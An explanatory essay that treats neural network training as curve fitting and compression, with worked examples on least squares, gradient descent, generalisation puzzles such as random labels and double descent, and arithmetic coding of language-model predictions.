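# Machine learning as curve fitting and compression: what the picture explains about large models, and where it fails

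## What does it mean to call a trained network a fitted curve?

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure that searches for a rule that agrees with them, instead of writing out the rule. The large language models behind today's chatbots are made with a family of such procedures called deep learning. The rule in deep learning is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, billions of them in a large language model. Statisticians have been adjusting numbers to match data for more than two centuries, and they call it curve fitting. A trained network is a fitted curve in the sense that it is a function whose numbers have been adjusted to make its outputs match given examples. This description is literally true for most of a language model's training but looser towards the end, and the reason is easier to see after an example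 small enough to work by hand.

### Five measurements of a seedling

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling once a week. Its true height in centimetres is the number of weeks plus one, but each reading may be off by a centimetre. The readings for weeks 0 to 4 are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4.

A straight line has the form y = ax + b, where x is the week and y the height. The numbers a and b are its parameters. To choose them, we need a score for how badly a line fits the data. The usual score is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and measurement. A score that training tries to make small is called a loss. Least squares picks the a and b with the smallest loss, and for a line there is a formula. The average week is 2 and the average height is 3. For each point, we take the week's difference from the average week and the height's difference from the average height. The products of these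 two differences add up to 8, and the squares of the week differences add up to 10. The slope a is therefore 8/10, or 0.8, and b is 3 − 0.8 × 2, or 1.4. The loss of this line is 0.72.

A polynomial with terms up to x⁴ has five parameters, enough to pass through all five points exactly, so its loss is zero. Strictly, interpolation means passing through every example, though people also use the word more loosely for answering a new case from similar known ones. The last two rows below are cases that neither curve was fitted to.

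| Week | True height | Measured | Line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 (new) | 4.5 | none | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 (new) | 6 | none | 5.4 | −24 |

Doing well on cases that were not among the examples is generalisation, and here the line generalises tolerably while the polynomial predicts a seedling 24 centimetres below ground. The polynomial has overfitted: it has bent itself to the gardener's mistakes as well as to the growth of the plant. The true rule, y = x + 1, has a loss of 0.8 on the five readings, worse than the line's 0.72 and much worse than the polynomial's zero. A low loss on the examples is thus no guarantee of having found the rule behind them. More data would help, since a polynomial with five parameters has far less room to chase individual errors in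 a hundred readings than in five. (Adding parameters does not always do harm, either. In very large models the error on new cases can fall again, an effect known as double descent.)

Week 3.5 falls within the range of the examples, but week 5 lies beyond that range and outside the training distribution, which is the mix of cases the examples come from and how often each occurs. The polynomial's error at week 5 is nearly twenty times its error at week 3.5.

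### One step of gradient descent

No formula gives the best parameters of a neural network, so training improves the parameters through small corrections, a method called gradient descent. The same method can fit the line, and one step is short enough to write out.

Gradient descent can start with a = 0 and b = 0, a line that predicts a height of zero every week and has a loss of 11. The partial derivative of the loss with respect to a measures how the loss changes when a rises very slightly and b stays fixed. It is the average over the five points of 2 × (prediction − measurement) × week, which comes to −15.2, so raising a would lower the loss steeply. The same calculation for b leaves out the week and gives −6, and these two derivatives make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its derivative. With a step size of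 0.05, a becomes 0.76 and b becomes 0.3, and the loss drops from 11 to about 2.1. The next step repeats the calculation from there. After two hundred steps, a and b are 0.80 and 1.40, the same values the formula gave.

A network replaces y = ax + b with a more flexible template. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021), Ajeya Cotra starts from the same straight line and then draws a tiny network with three inputs, two intermediate values and two outputs. Each intermediate value is a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a function that turns negative results into zero. The outputs are computed from the intermediate values in the same way. This gives the network ten parameters, usually called weights. Turning negatives into zero puts bends in the curve. Without it, weighted sums of weighted sums would only produce another straight line, or the equivalent in more dimensions.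 Cotra notes that, by a theorem, a network with enough intermediate values can represent virtually any function with some setting of its weights. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that setting.

Training uses gradient descent to find the curve that fits the examples, taking the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. The full set of examples is too large to go through at every step, so the usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a small random batch.

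### From the seedling to a language model

A language model is also a function. Its input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned into lists of numbers. For each token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than a hundred thousand, it outputs the probability that the token comes next. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and evaluates the function again.

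The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Using base-2 logarithms gives the loss in bits. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and at one hundredth it is about 6.6 bits.

Text differs from the seedling example because the same words can continue in several ways, so there is often no single right answer for the curve to pass through. Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text has "centimetres" three times out of four and "inches" the fourth time. A model that gives them probabilities of 75% and 25% has an average loss of 0.81 bits. An even split raises the loss to 1 bit, and putting 99% on "centimetres" raises it to 1.67, because the loss is then very large whenever "inches" appears. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the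 real frequencies. Pretraining therefore fits a surface of frequencies, with one set for every possible preceding text, and the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

Each token in a document serves as one example, with everything before it as the input, so examples are plentiful and nobody has to label them. The Chinese company Moonshot fitted a model of one trillion parameters to 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese laboratory, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks.

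Learning to predict a large body of text in this way is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller and fully open model, describes a typical order: pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, some intermediate stages, then supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

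These last three stages fit different things. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the text to good answers to requests, so it is curve fitting in the same sense as before. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. It still uses given examples, but the model has to match comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a scorer rates them, and the update makes highly rated ones more probable. The scorer can be, for example, a program that checks a mathematical result or a second model that imitates human judgements.

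The seedling comparison fits reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, less well. Gradient steps still adjust parameters to improve a number, but nothing corresponds to the seedling's measured heights. The model generates its own examples, which change as it changes, and an answer can score highly without resembling anything a person wrote. Reinforcement learning is curve fitting only if the term covers any adjustment of parameters towards a better score. That use is defensible but broader than the statistician's, and someone who argues that a model can only reproduce its data because it is a fitted curve has usually switched between the two meanings.

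### How "curve fitting" became a criticism

Calling a network a fitted curve was not a criticism when the phrase entered the study of neural networks. In 1988, *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, by Broomhead and Lowe of a British defence laboratory, proposed treating a network as a surface in a high-dimensional space. Training examples are points on the surface, learning fits the surface to those points, and generalisation is interpolation between them, in the looser sense of the word. Broomhead and Lowe wanted this picture because mathematicians already knew a good deal about fitting surfaces, whereas designing a network was, in their words, "an empirical art".

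They also tested this by training a network on 250 examples of a simple rule, x → 4x(1 − x), which produces a chaotic sequence when applied repeatedly, and checking it on 250 other points. As they added units, the errors on the old and new points fell together until there were about thirty units, then levelled off. As the number of units approached 250, enough to fit every example exactly, the error on the examples fell sharply again, but the error on the new points stayed roughly the same. They warned that with noisy data, a surface that passes through every example may swing wildly between them, as the seedling polynomial does. A second rule, whose graph has a sudden jump, gave errors several orders of magnitude larger. This also fits the picture, because a smooth surface follows a jump badly.

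Thirty years later, Judea Pearl used the same words as a complaint. Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, said in a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, that the achievements of deep learning amounted to "just curve fitting". But he also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. His objection was that associations in data cannot by themselves answer questions about causes. He later gave up part of this objection. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, his co-author Dana Mackenzie (2023) asked whether AI programs were still at the level of fitting functions to data, and Pearl replied that this had changed, because text can itself contain causal information.

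In February 2024, François Chollet, an AI researcher known for a test of abstract reasoning, described large language models as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset. He said they work by memorisation and interpolation and are very useful for known tasks that match the training distribution, but lack the ability to adapt to novelty.

Calling a network a fitted curve isn't enough to support either criticism. If a large enough network can represent virtually any function given the right weights, the phrase rules out almost nothing about what the network might do. Pearl also needed a premise about which kinds of question a given kind of data can answer, and Chollet needed one about how fitted curves behave far from the examples they were fitted to. The disagreement is about these premises, and both can be tested.

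### What the picture is meant to explain

People who use the description seriously, whether or not they are critics, say it explains why large models learn common patterns well, lose or distort rare ones, and rely on proxies. A proxy is a feature that correlates with the intended one in training but can stop correlating with it later.

The first two follow, at least in outline, from the loss being an average. Suppose a grammatical regularity helps predict one token in a hundred, reducing the loss on each by a tenth of a bit. Learning it lowers the average loss by a thousandth of a bit. Learning a fact that occurs ten times in a trillion tokens, and reduces the loss by ten bits each time, lowers the average by only a ten-billionth of a bit. The regularity therefore lowers the average loss ten million times as much as the fact does. If the parameters cannot hold everything, or training stops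 before the loss reaches its minimum, one would expect the network to miss the fact before it misses the regularity. But a network with enough parameters might store the rare fact exactly, just as the polynomial had enough coefficients to fit every reading, including the mistakes.

For the third habit, we can return to the seedling and suppose that the gardener also took one photograph a week, starting in week 1, so that the number of photographs always equalled the plant's age. A rule that computes height from age and a rule that computes it from the number of photographs have the same parameters, and on the five readings they make the same predictions and have the same loss of 0.72. But for a four-week-old plant that nobody has photographed, the first rule predicts 4.6 centimetres and the second 1.4. The gradient depends only on the outputs for the training examples and on how the parameters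 affect them, so it is the same whichever rule the gardener had in mind.

As the photographs show, many curves can fit the same examples, so calling a network a fitted curve doesn't tell us which one training will find. In the seedling example, a person chose a line over a polynomial. In a large network, the result depends on the network's design, the starting values of its weights and the path gradient descent takes from there. Predicting how the network will handle new cases requires knowing which curves this combination tends to produce.

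Calling a network a fitted curve also doesn't specify how it computes its output. A printed table of sums and the schoolbook method of carrying digits give identical answers for every pair of numbers in the table, so they are the same curve over that range, though only the method works for larger numbers. Scott Alexander makes a related point about language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). He argues that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either; in the same way, training a model to predict the next token doesn't show what steps it goes through to make the prediction. The analogy shows that it is unsafe to infer the mechanism from the objective, but neither the analogy nor a model's good results can establish what the mechanism is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right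 for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) acknowledges that an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics two months earlier, but still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks.

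## Why does a curve with billions of parameters generalise at all?

The polynomial that put the seedling 24 centimetres below ground had five parameters, one for each reading. Image classifiers in the 2010s commonly had dozens of parameters for each training image. They classified every training image correctly and still did well on new ones, which classical statistics gave no reason to expect.

The classical argument for using few parameters is based on the whole set of curves a method can produce. A small set is unlikely to contain a curve that fits thousands of examples by luck, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. But a set rich enough to fit any examples will contain a good fit whether or not there is a pattern, so a good fit is not evidence of one. A defender of this argument could reply that although a network's weights may allow almost any curve, gradient descent only reaches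 a small, well-behaved part of the set.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a network able to memorise random labels can still generalise when trained on real ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training. They replaced every training label with a random one, which left no real pattern to learn, and trained a network of 1.6 million parameters with the same settings as before. It reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on new photographs, about the same as guessing. Trained on the real labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training photographs, but it scored 85.75% on new ones.

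When only some of the labels were randomised, the network still fitted all of them, and its error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

Regularisers are precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of each picture. The network scored 85.75% without either of these and 89.05% with both, so they help, but they are evidently not the reason that it generalises.

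Gradient descent can therefore reach curves that fit pure noise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this doesn't refute the classical theorems. The theorems guarantee good generalisation for small sets of curves but leave the outcome open for large ones, so they can't explain the 85.75%. The network and the training procedure were the same in both runs and only the labels differed, so the explanation has to involve the structure of the real data and which of the many perfectly fitting curves training picks.

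### How gradient descent picks one fit out of many

Suppose a shopper wants to work out the price of each fruit from a single receipt, which shows one apple and two pears for 5 euros. The prices a and p must satisfy a + 2p = 5, and infinitely many pairs do. Apples could cost 5 euros and pears nothing, or apples nothing and pears 2.50. Both pairs fit the receipt equally well, but for two apples and a pear, the first predicts a total of 10 euros and the second 2.50.

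Gradient descent can start with both prices at zero. The loss is the squared gap between the predicted total and 5. Its derivative is 2 × (prediction − 5) for the apple price and twice that for the pear price, because the receipt has one apple and two pears. Every step therefore changes the pear price by twice as much as the apple price. With a step size of 0.05, the prices go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). The error halves each time, and the prices settle at 1 and 2.

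Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, or the length of an arrow from (0, 0) to the pair. Its norm is about 2.24, against 5 for (5, 0) and 2.5 for (0, 2.5). Moving from (1, 2) to another pair that fits must leave the total unchanged, for example by adding 2 to the apple price and taking 1 off the pear price. Such a move is at right angles to the arrow, so by Pythagoras it makes the arrow longer. Gradient descent never moves in that direction, so if it starts from (3, 0) instead, it stops at (3.4, 0.8), which also fits but has a norm of about 3.5.

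The preference for small weights comes from gradient descent and its starting point, not from the loss. Zhang and colleagues derived this result for linear models with any number of examples and parameters. Each update adds a multiple of some example to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the examples. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all exact fits. The proof doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, which are not linear in their weights.

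### Double descent

A preference among perfect fits also explains how extra parameters can reduce the error on new cases. Suppose apples really cost 1 euro and pears 2, and the shopper now has two different receipts. Ten apples and ten pears came to 30 euros, which is right. Ten apples and eleven pears came to 33 euros, one too many, because the cashier made a mistake. The second purchase also came in a free bag. Three models of increasing size give these predictions:

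| Model | Fitted prices | Ten apples (really 10) | Ten pears (really 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all fruit | 1.54 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Apples and pears | 0 and 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Apples, pears and bag | 1, 2 and 1 | 10 | 20 |

The model with one price is too crude to fit both receipts. With two prices there is exactly one way to fit both, so the whole mistake has to go into the price of fruit, and the forecasts get worse. With three prices there are many ways to fit, and the one with the smallest norm charges the mistake to the bag, where it does no harm to a forecast about fruit. (The numbers come out unusually neatly here. With other receipts, the bag might absorb only part of the mistake.)

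Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found this pattern on real data and called it double descent. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a weighted sum of random wave-shaped features, taking the smallest-norm solution whenever several fitted. As they added features, the error on new images fell, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, equal to the number of images. At the peak the model couldn't classify digits at all. With more features the error fell again, ending lower than that of the best small model.

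An ordinary two-layer network, trained on 4,000 digits by gradient descent, behaved similarly. Its threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, because each of the 4,000 images has ten outputs to match. Random forests, which average many decision trees and aren't neural networks, also showed a second descent. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the fitted curve fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

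The shape of the graph depends partly on how one counts parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention 2023 work by Curth and others, which argued that for several of these methods the second descent disappears if the horizontal axis shows the effective number of parameters. The 2023 work doesn't cover deep networks.

### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

A small norm is one version of a more general idea, that training tends to find simple functions among the many that fit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this idea in a system small enough to analyse in detail. The inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and each function assigned 0 or 1 to every string. If a learner sees the answers for 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) match all of those answers but differ on the other 64 inputs. Picking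 one of these functions at random gives no better than chance accuracy on the unseen inputs.

Researchers set an untrained network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each setting computed. They measured a function's complexity by how poorly its 128 outputs, written as one string, could be compressed. Any particular simple function came up far more often than any particular complex one, with the probability roughly halving for each additional bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute something simple as something complex. By contrast, a function chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions is almost always complex.

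The training examples then filter out most functions that are often wrong. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has a chance of 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850, of matching 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues combined this filter with how often random weights produce each level of complexity, and predicted fairly well which complexities trained networks would end up with. Much of the preference for simple functions therefore seems to exist before gradient descent begins, in the way weights translate into functions.

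A correlation between simplicity and success would not rule out some other property of networks as the cause. Mingard and colleagues therefore weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered network still favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵, but complex functions are so numerous that this preference was too weak. The network fitted all 64 training examples but did significantly worse than the original on unseen inputs when the target was simple. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly. Widening the starting range also hurt generalisation on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, in tests with 1,000 and 5,000 training images. These networks and data sets are small, and Mingard and colleagues expect that in models like GPT-4 the training procedure adds important preferences of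 its own.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. One can let a polynomial use all its higher powers but add to the loss a penalty that grows with the power. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions that rules out none. In his tests, a degree-15 polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, regardless of the amount of data or the complexity of the true curve. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 gave a reasonable curve on structured data and could also fit pure noise perfectly, as the network did with random labels. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduced the results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

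He also cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with a low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. This method is only practical for small networks, but the result agrees with Mingard and colleagues' finding. It suggests that the receipt example shows how a preference can arise, but that the mechanism it illustrates is not the main source of the preference in deep networks.

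Wilson's mathematical argument uses a bound that is decades old. Before seeing the data, give every possible function a weight P, such that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples. The number of available functions doesn't appear, only the weight of the function that training found. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ the allowance is 83 points, which is next to useless. Usually P is larger for functions with shorter descriptions. Wilson reports that such a bound guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

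### What counts as simple?

The bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, even weights that favour complicated functions. It is informative only if training finds a function that was given a high weight, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this depends on an assumption about the problem. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation without such an assumption. In their view, the name "Occam's razor" makes a claim about the data look like a principle of method.

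Their other difficulty is that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one writes it down. Suppose the shopper's receipt counts pears in pairs, so that it lists one apple and one pair of pears for 5 euros. Gradient descent from zero now gives 2.50 for the apple and 2.50 for the pair, or 1.25 per pear. It predicts 6.25 euros for two apples and a pear, where the earlier version predicted 4, even though only the unit has changed.

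A smaller norm does not reliably go with better predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear method and got a 1.2% error on new digits. When they transformed the images first, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. They called the smallest-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

Simplicity, in the sense of having a short formula, does not reliably predict what a network can learn. Imagine a hundred switches and a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. This rule, called parity, takes one line to state. But a guess at the group that is wrong by a single switch predicts the lamp correctly half the time, no better than chance, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on unless the group is very small. Algebra can still find the group if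 the data contain no errors, but it also fails when a share of the observations is wrong. Protein structure is the opposite case. Nobody has a short formula that turns a protein's chemical sequence into its folded shape, yet by 2020 AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, had learned to predict many shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

Protein structure may well be simple in some other sense that suits networks, but if the only evidence is that a network learned the task, simplicity doesn't explain the learning. Mingard and colleagues avoid this circularity by choosing their measure of simplicity beforehand and then varying the network's preference for simple functions, though only in systems far smaller than AlphaFold. For large networks trained on natural data, no agreed measure predicts which functions they will learn.

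It seems more promising to ask which preference suits which kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teney and others, who trace the preference for simple functions to a common network component that turns negative values into zero. By their account, this preference is nearly ideal for recognising images but poorly suited to data in tables. Such an explanation does not offer one principle for all learning, but experiments can test it one domain at a time. The same preference can also do harm when the simplest feature that fits the data is a proxy.

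### Are dense examples enough?

Some neuroscientists instead attribute generalisation mainly to the data. With only a few readings from a narrow range, as for the seedling, a model has to find the underlying rule to predict anything beyond them. But with millions of varied examples, almost every new case lies close to several old ones, and a flexible curve can predict it by interpolation, in the looser sense, without representing a rule. A network fitted to many points on a stretch of a sine wave predicts new points on that stretch well and typically goes wrong outside it. On this view, interpolation may be enough for much of perception and behaviour, in brains as well as in machines. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) calls this kind of learning "direct fit" and concludes from simulations that it is a viable way of learning to see.

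Whether a new input is close to a training example depends on how distance is measured. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and even if each could only be high or low, there would be 2³⁰⁷² possible pictures. Fifty thousand examples are sparse in that space. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle can differ more, pixel by pixel, than two photographs of one face at different angles. Wilson uses this case to explain that neural networks are distinctive, at least by degree, because they learn which inputs to treat as similar. Once a network represents faces by their angle, it can predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on quite different angles. Dense sampling can therefore explain good predictions only together with an account of how the network learned that measure of distance.

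Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, objects to the whole statistical picture in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. He grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning are almost identical to those of fitting a statistical model, but he thinks training is more like teaching a student mathematics than estimating a curve. A student who practises both algebra and calculus gets no worse at calculus, and large networks tend to benefit from training on a mixture of sources. In classical estimation, a mixture of two sources is harder to fit than either one alone.

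Barak's best evidence comes from networks trained on images without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts. A simple linear classifier on top of such a network can sort the images into classes, so the network has learned something useful for a task it wasn't trained to do. Barak and two colleagues also joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with them. The combination worked with little loss of accuracy, which is surprising if each network is merely a curve fitted to its own targets. These results are compatible with a network being a fitted curve, but they show that expectations drawn from curves built from fixed functions, such as the powers of x in a polynomial, can be badly wrong for curves built from learned ones.

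Barak also doubts that having more parameters than examples matters much to the success of deep learning, and language models support his view. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, was trained on more than fifteen tokens per parameter. Pretraining usually goes through most of the text about once, and the resulting models don't strictly interpolate it, which would require assigning a probability of 1 to each actual next token.

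When a model first meets a passage, it predicts the text before the update that uses it, so its training loss already measures generalisation, except on text that occurs more than once. This rules out a gap between training and test accuracy like the one Zhang and colleagues produced, 100% against 9.78%. The puzzle is instead why the loss on new text falls so far. A vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and although most are gibberish, nearly every longer passage that a person writes is new. To predict such a passage from similar text it has seen, a model must have learned what counts as similar.

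## In what sense is a trained network a compressed copy of its data?

People who call a language model a compressed copy of the internet may mean that its predictions let us store text in far fewer bits and restore it exactly, which is lossless compression. Or they may mean that the weights alone are a rough record of the training data, as a JPEG is of a photograph, which is lossy compression. The lossless claim is a mathematical fact about any model that outputs probabilities, while the lossy claim needs measurements because it concerns what a particular set of weights contains.

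### Prediction as lossless compression

Storing a token takes −log₂ p bits, which is its cross-entropy loss, where p is the probability the model gave it. If a model gives four tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64, they take 1, 2, 3 and 6 bits, or 12 in all. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand the same probability would need about 66 bits for the same four tokens.

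Arithmetic coding is a method that turns these costs into an actual file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each token in the vocabulary, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. The coder keeps the slice of the token that actually comes next, evaluates the model again with that token added, and divides the slice in the same way. The slices can be in any order, provided that the coder and the decoder use the same one. For the four tokens, it might go like this:

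| Probability | Slice | Remaining interval | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | first half | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/4 | last quarter | 0.375 to 0.5 | 11 |
| 1/8 | third eighth | 0.40625 to 0.421875 | 010 |
| 1/64 | sixth sixty-fourth | 0.40747 to 0.40771 | 000101 |

The final interval is 1/4096 wide, and the binary fraction 0.011010000101 identifies it in twelve digits. To restore the text, the decoder evaluates the same model, finds the slice that contains this number, outputs the corresponding token and repeats for the next token. It therefore needs an exact copy of the model as well as the twelve digits.

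Each token here takes a whole number of digits because every probability is a power of one half. Other probabilities give slices that don't line up with binary digits, but the rounding happens only once, at the end of the message. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, puts the excess at a couple of bits for a long sequence. A code that gave each token its own whole number of digits would waste much more, because a token with a probability of 99% needs only 0.014 bits but would take up at least one digit.

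Since the training loss is the average of these bit counts, lowering the loss is the same as shortening the file. Conversely, any compression program can serve as a predictor if we give the highest probability to the continuation that adds the fewest bits to the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used the ordinary compression program gzip in this way to complete photographs from the first half of each row of pixels. Both gzip and a large language model given the same task produced incoherent results, but gzip's were noisier.

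### Text, images and speech

Delétang and colleagues also measured how well language models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their models included Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind trained almost entirely on text, and a 3.2-million-parameter network that they trained themselves on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia text. They compared these with two general-purpose programs, gzip and LZMA2, and two specialised ones, PNG for images and FLAC for sound. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

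| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract has lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

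The small network more than doubles the size of images and speech, as one would expect of a curve fitted to text. Far from its training distribution, it gives very low probabilities to the bytes that actually occur, so each takes many bits to encode. Chinchilla also had hardly any images or sound in its training data, yet it compresses both better than the specialised programs do. Its weights stay fixed, but it predicts each byte from the bytes before it, and its predictions improve over the course of a 2,048-byte piece. On random bytes, which no method can shorten, Chinchilla's output was 100.8% of the original size.

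AI companies have begun to publish this kind of measurement as a record of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor and gives the average loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that they had not seen. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the compressed file 23% shorter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

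Compression only partly measures what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same loss. Their scores on a general capabilities index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models, though he is unsure whether this holds for leading companies' closed models.

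### Counting the model as part of the file

Decompressing a file that was compressed with Chinchilla requires Chinchilla itself. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so including them brings the total to 14,008% of the original gigabyte. The small network's parameters add less than one percentage point, and it still does better than LZMA2 even with them included. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the space it saved over LZMA2 exceeded the size of its parameters.

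The length of a two-part code is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data to someone who has the model. Suppose a text uses "centimetres" 750 times and "inches" 250 times, and we want to record the order in which they appear. Without a model, each occurrence takes 1 bit, or 1,000 bits in all. A model with a single number, the share of "centimetres", takes about 10 bits to write down and reduces the average to 0.81 bits per occurrence, for a total of about 821 bits.

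A model that listed all thousand choices in order would leave nothing to encode, but the list would be as long as the record it replaced. The seedling polynomial similarly moved the gardener's measurement errors from the data into the model without saving any space. Whether a model saves space also depends on the amount of data. Recording only four choices, three of them "centimetres", takes about 5.6 bits in total with the single-number model and 4 bits without it.

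Better models can reduce the total, but only down to the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, write the relation for language models as

K(data) ≤ K(model) + L(data given the model) + a constant,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and L is the code length. No procedure can compute K in general, so a compressor can only show that it is no larger than a certain number. The true value may be far smaller. A short program prints a million digits of pi, whereas a language model that has neither stored the digits nor worked them out needs about 3.3 bits for each one. A low loss is thus no proof that a model has found the simplest description of its data.

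The figure of 14,008% comes from testing a very large model on a fairly small file. At the scale of pretraining, the weights add little to the total size. A model with 70 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 45 terabytes of text at three bytes per token. If it compressed this text as well as Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia, the compressed text would take up about 3.7 terabytes and the weights another 0.14. Together they would be less than a tenth of the original size, and a decoder could use them to restore every word. Text from the web may well compress worse than Wikipedia, though.

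The compressed file can even leave out the weights. In prequential coding, the sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both train on that batch before the next one. The file contains only the training program and the encoded batches. For a model that goes through its text once, the losses recorded during pretraining therefore add up to the length of a lossless encoding of that text. Delétang and colleagues note that for large networks this method gives a shorter total than sending the weights, but both sides have to run the entire training.

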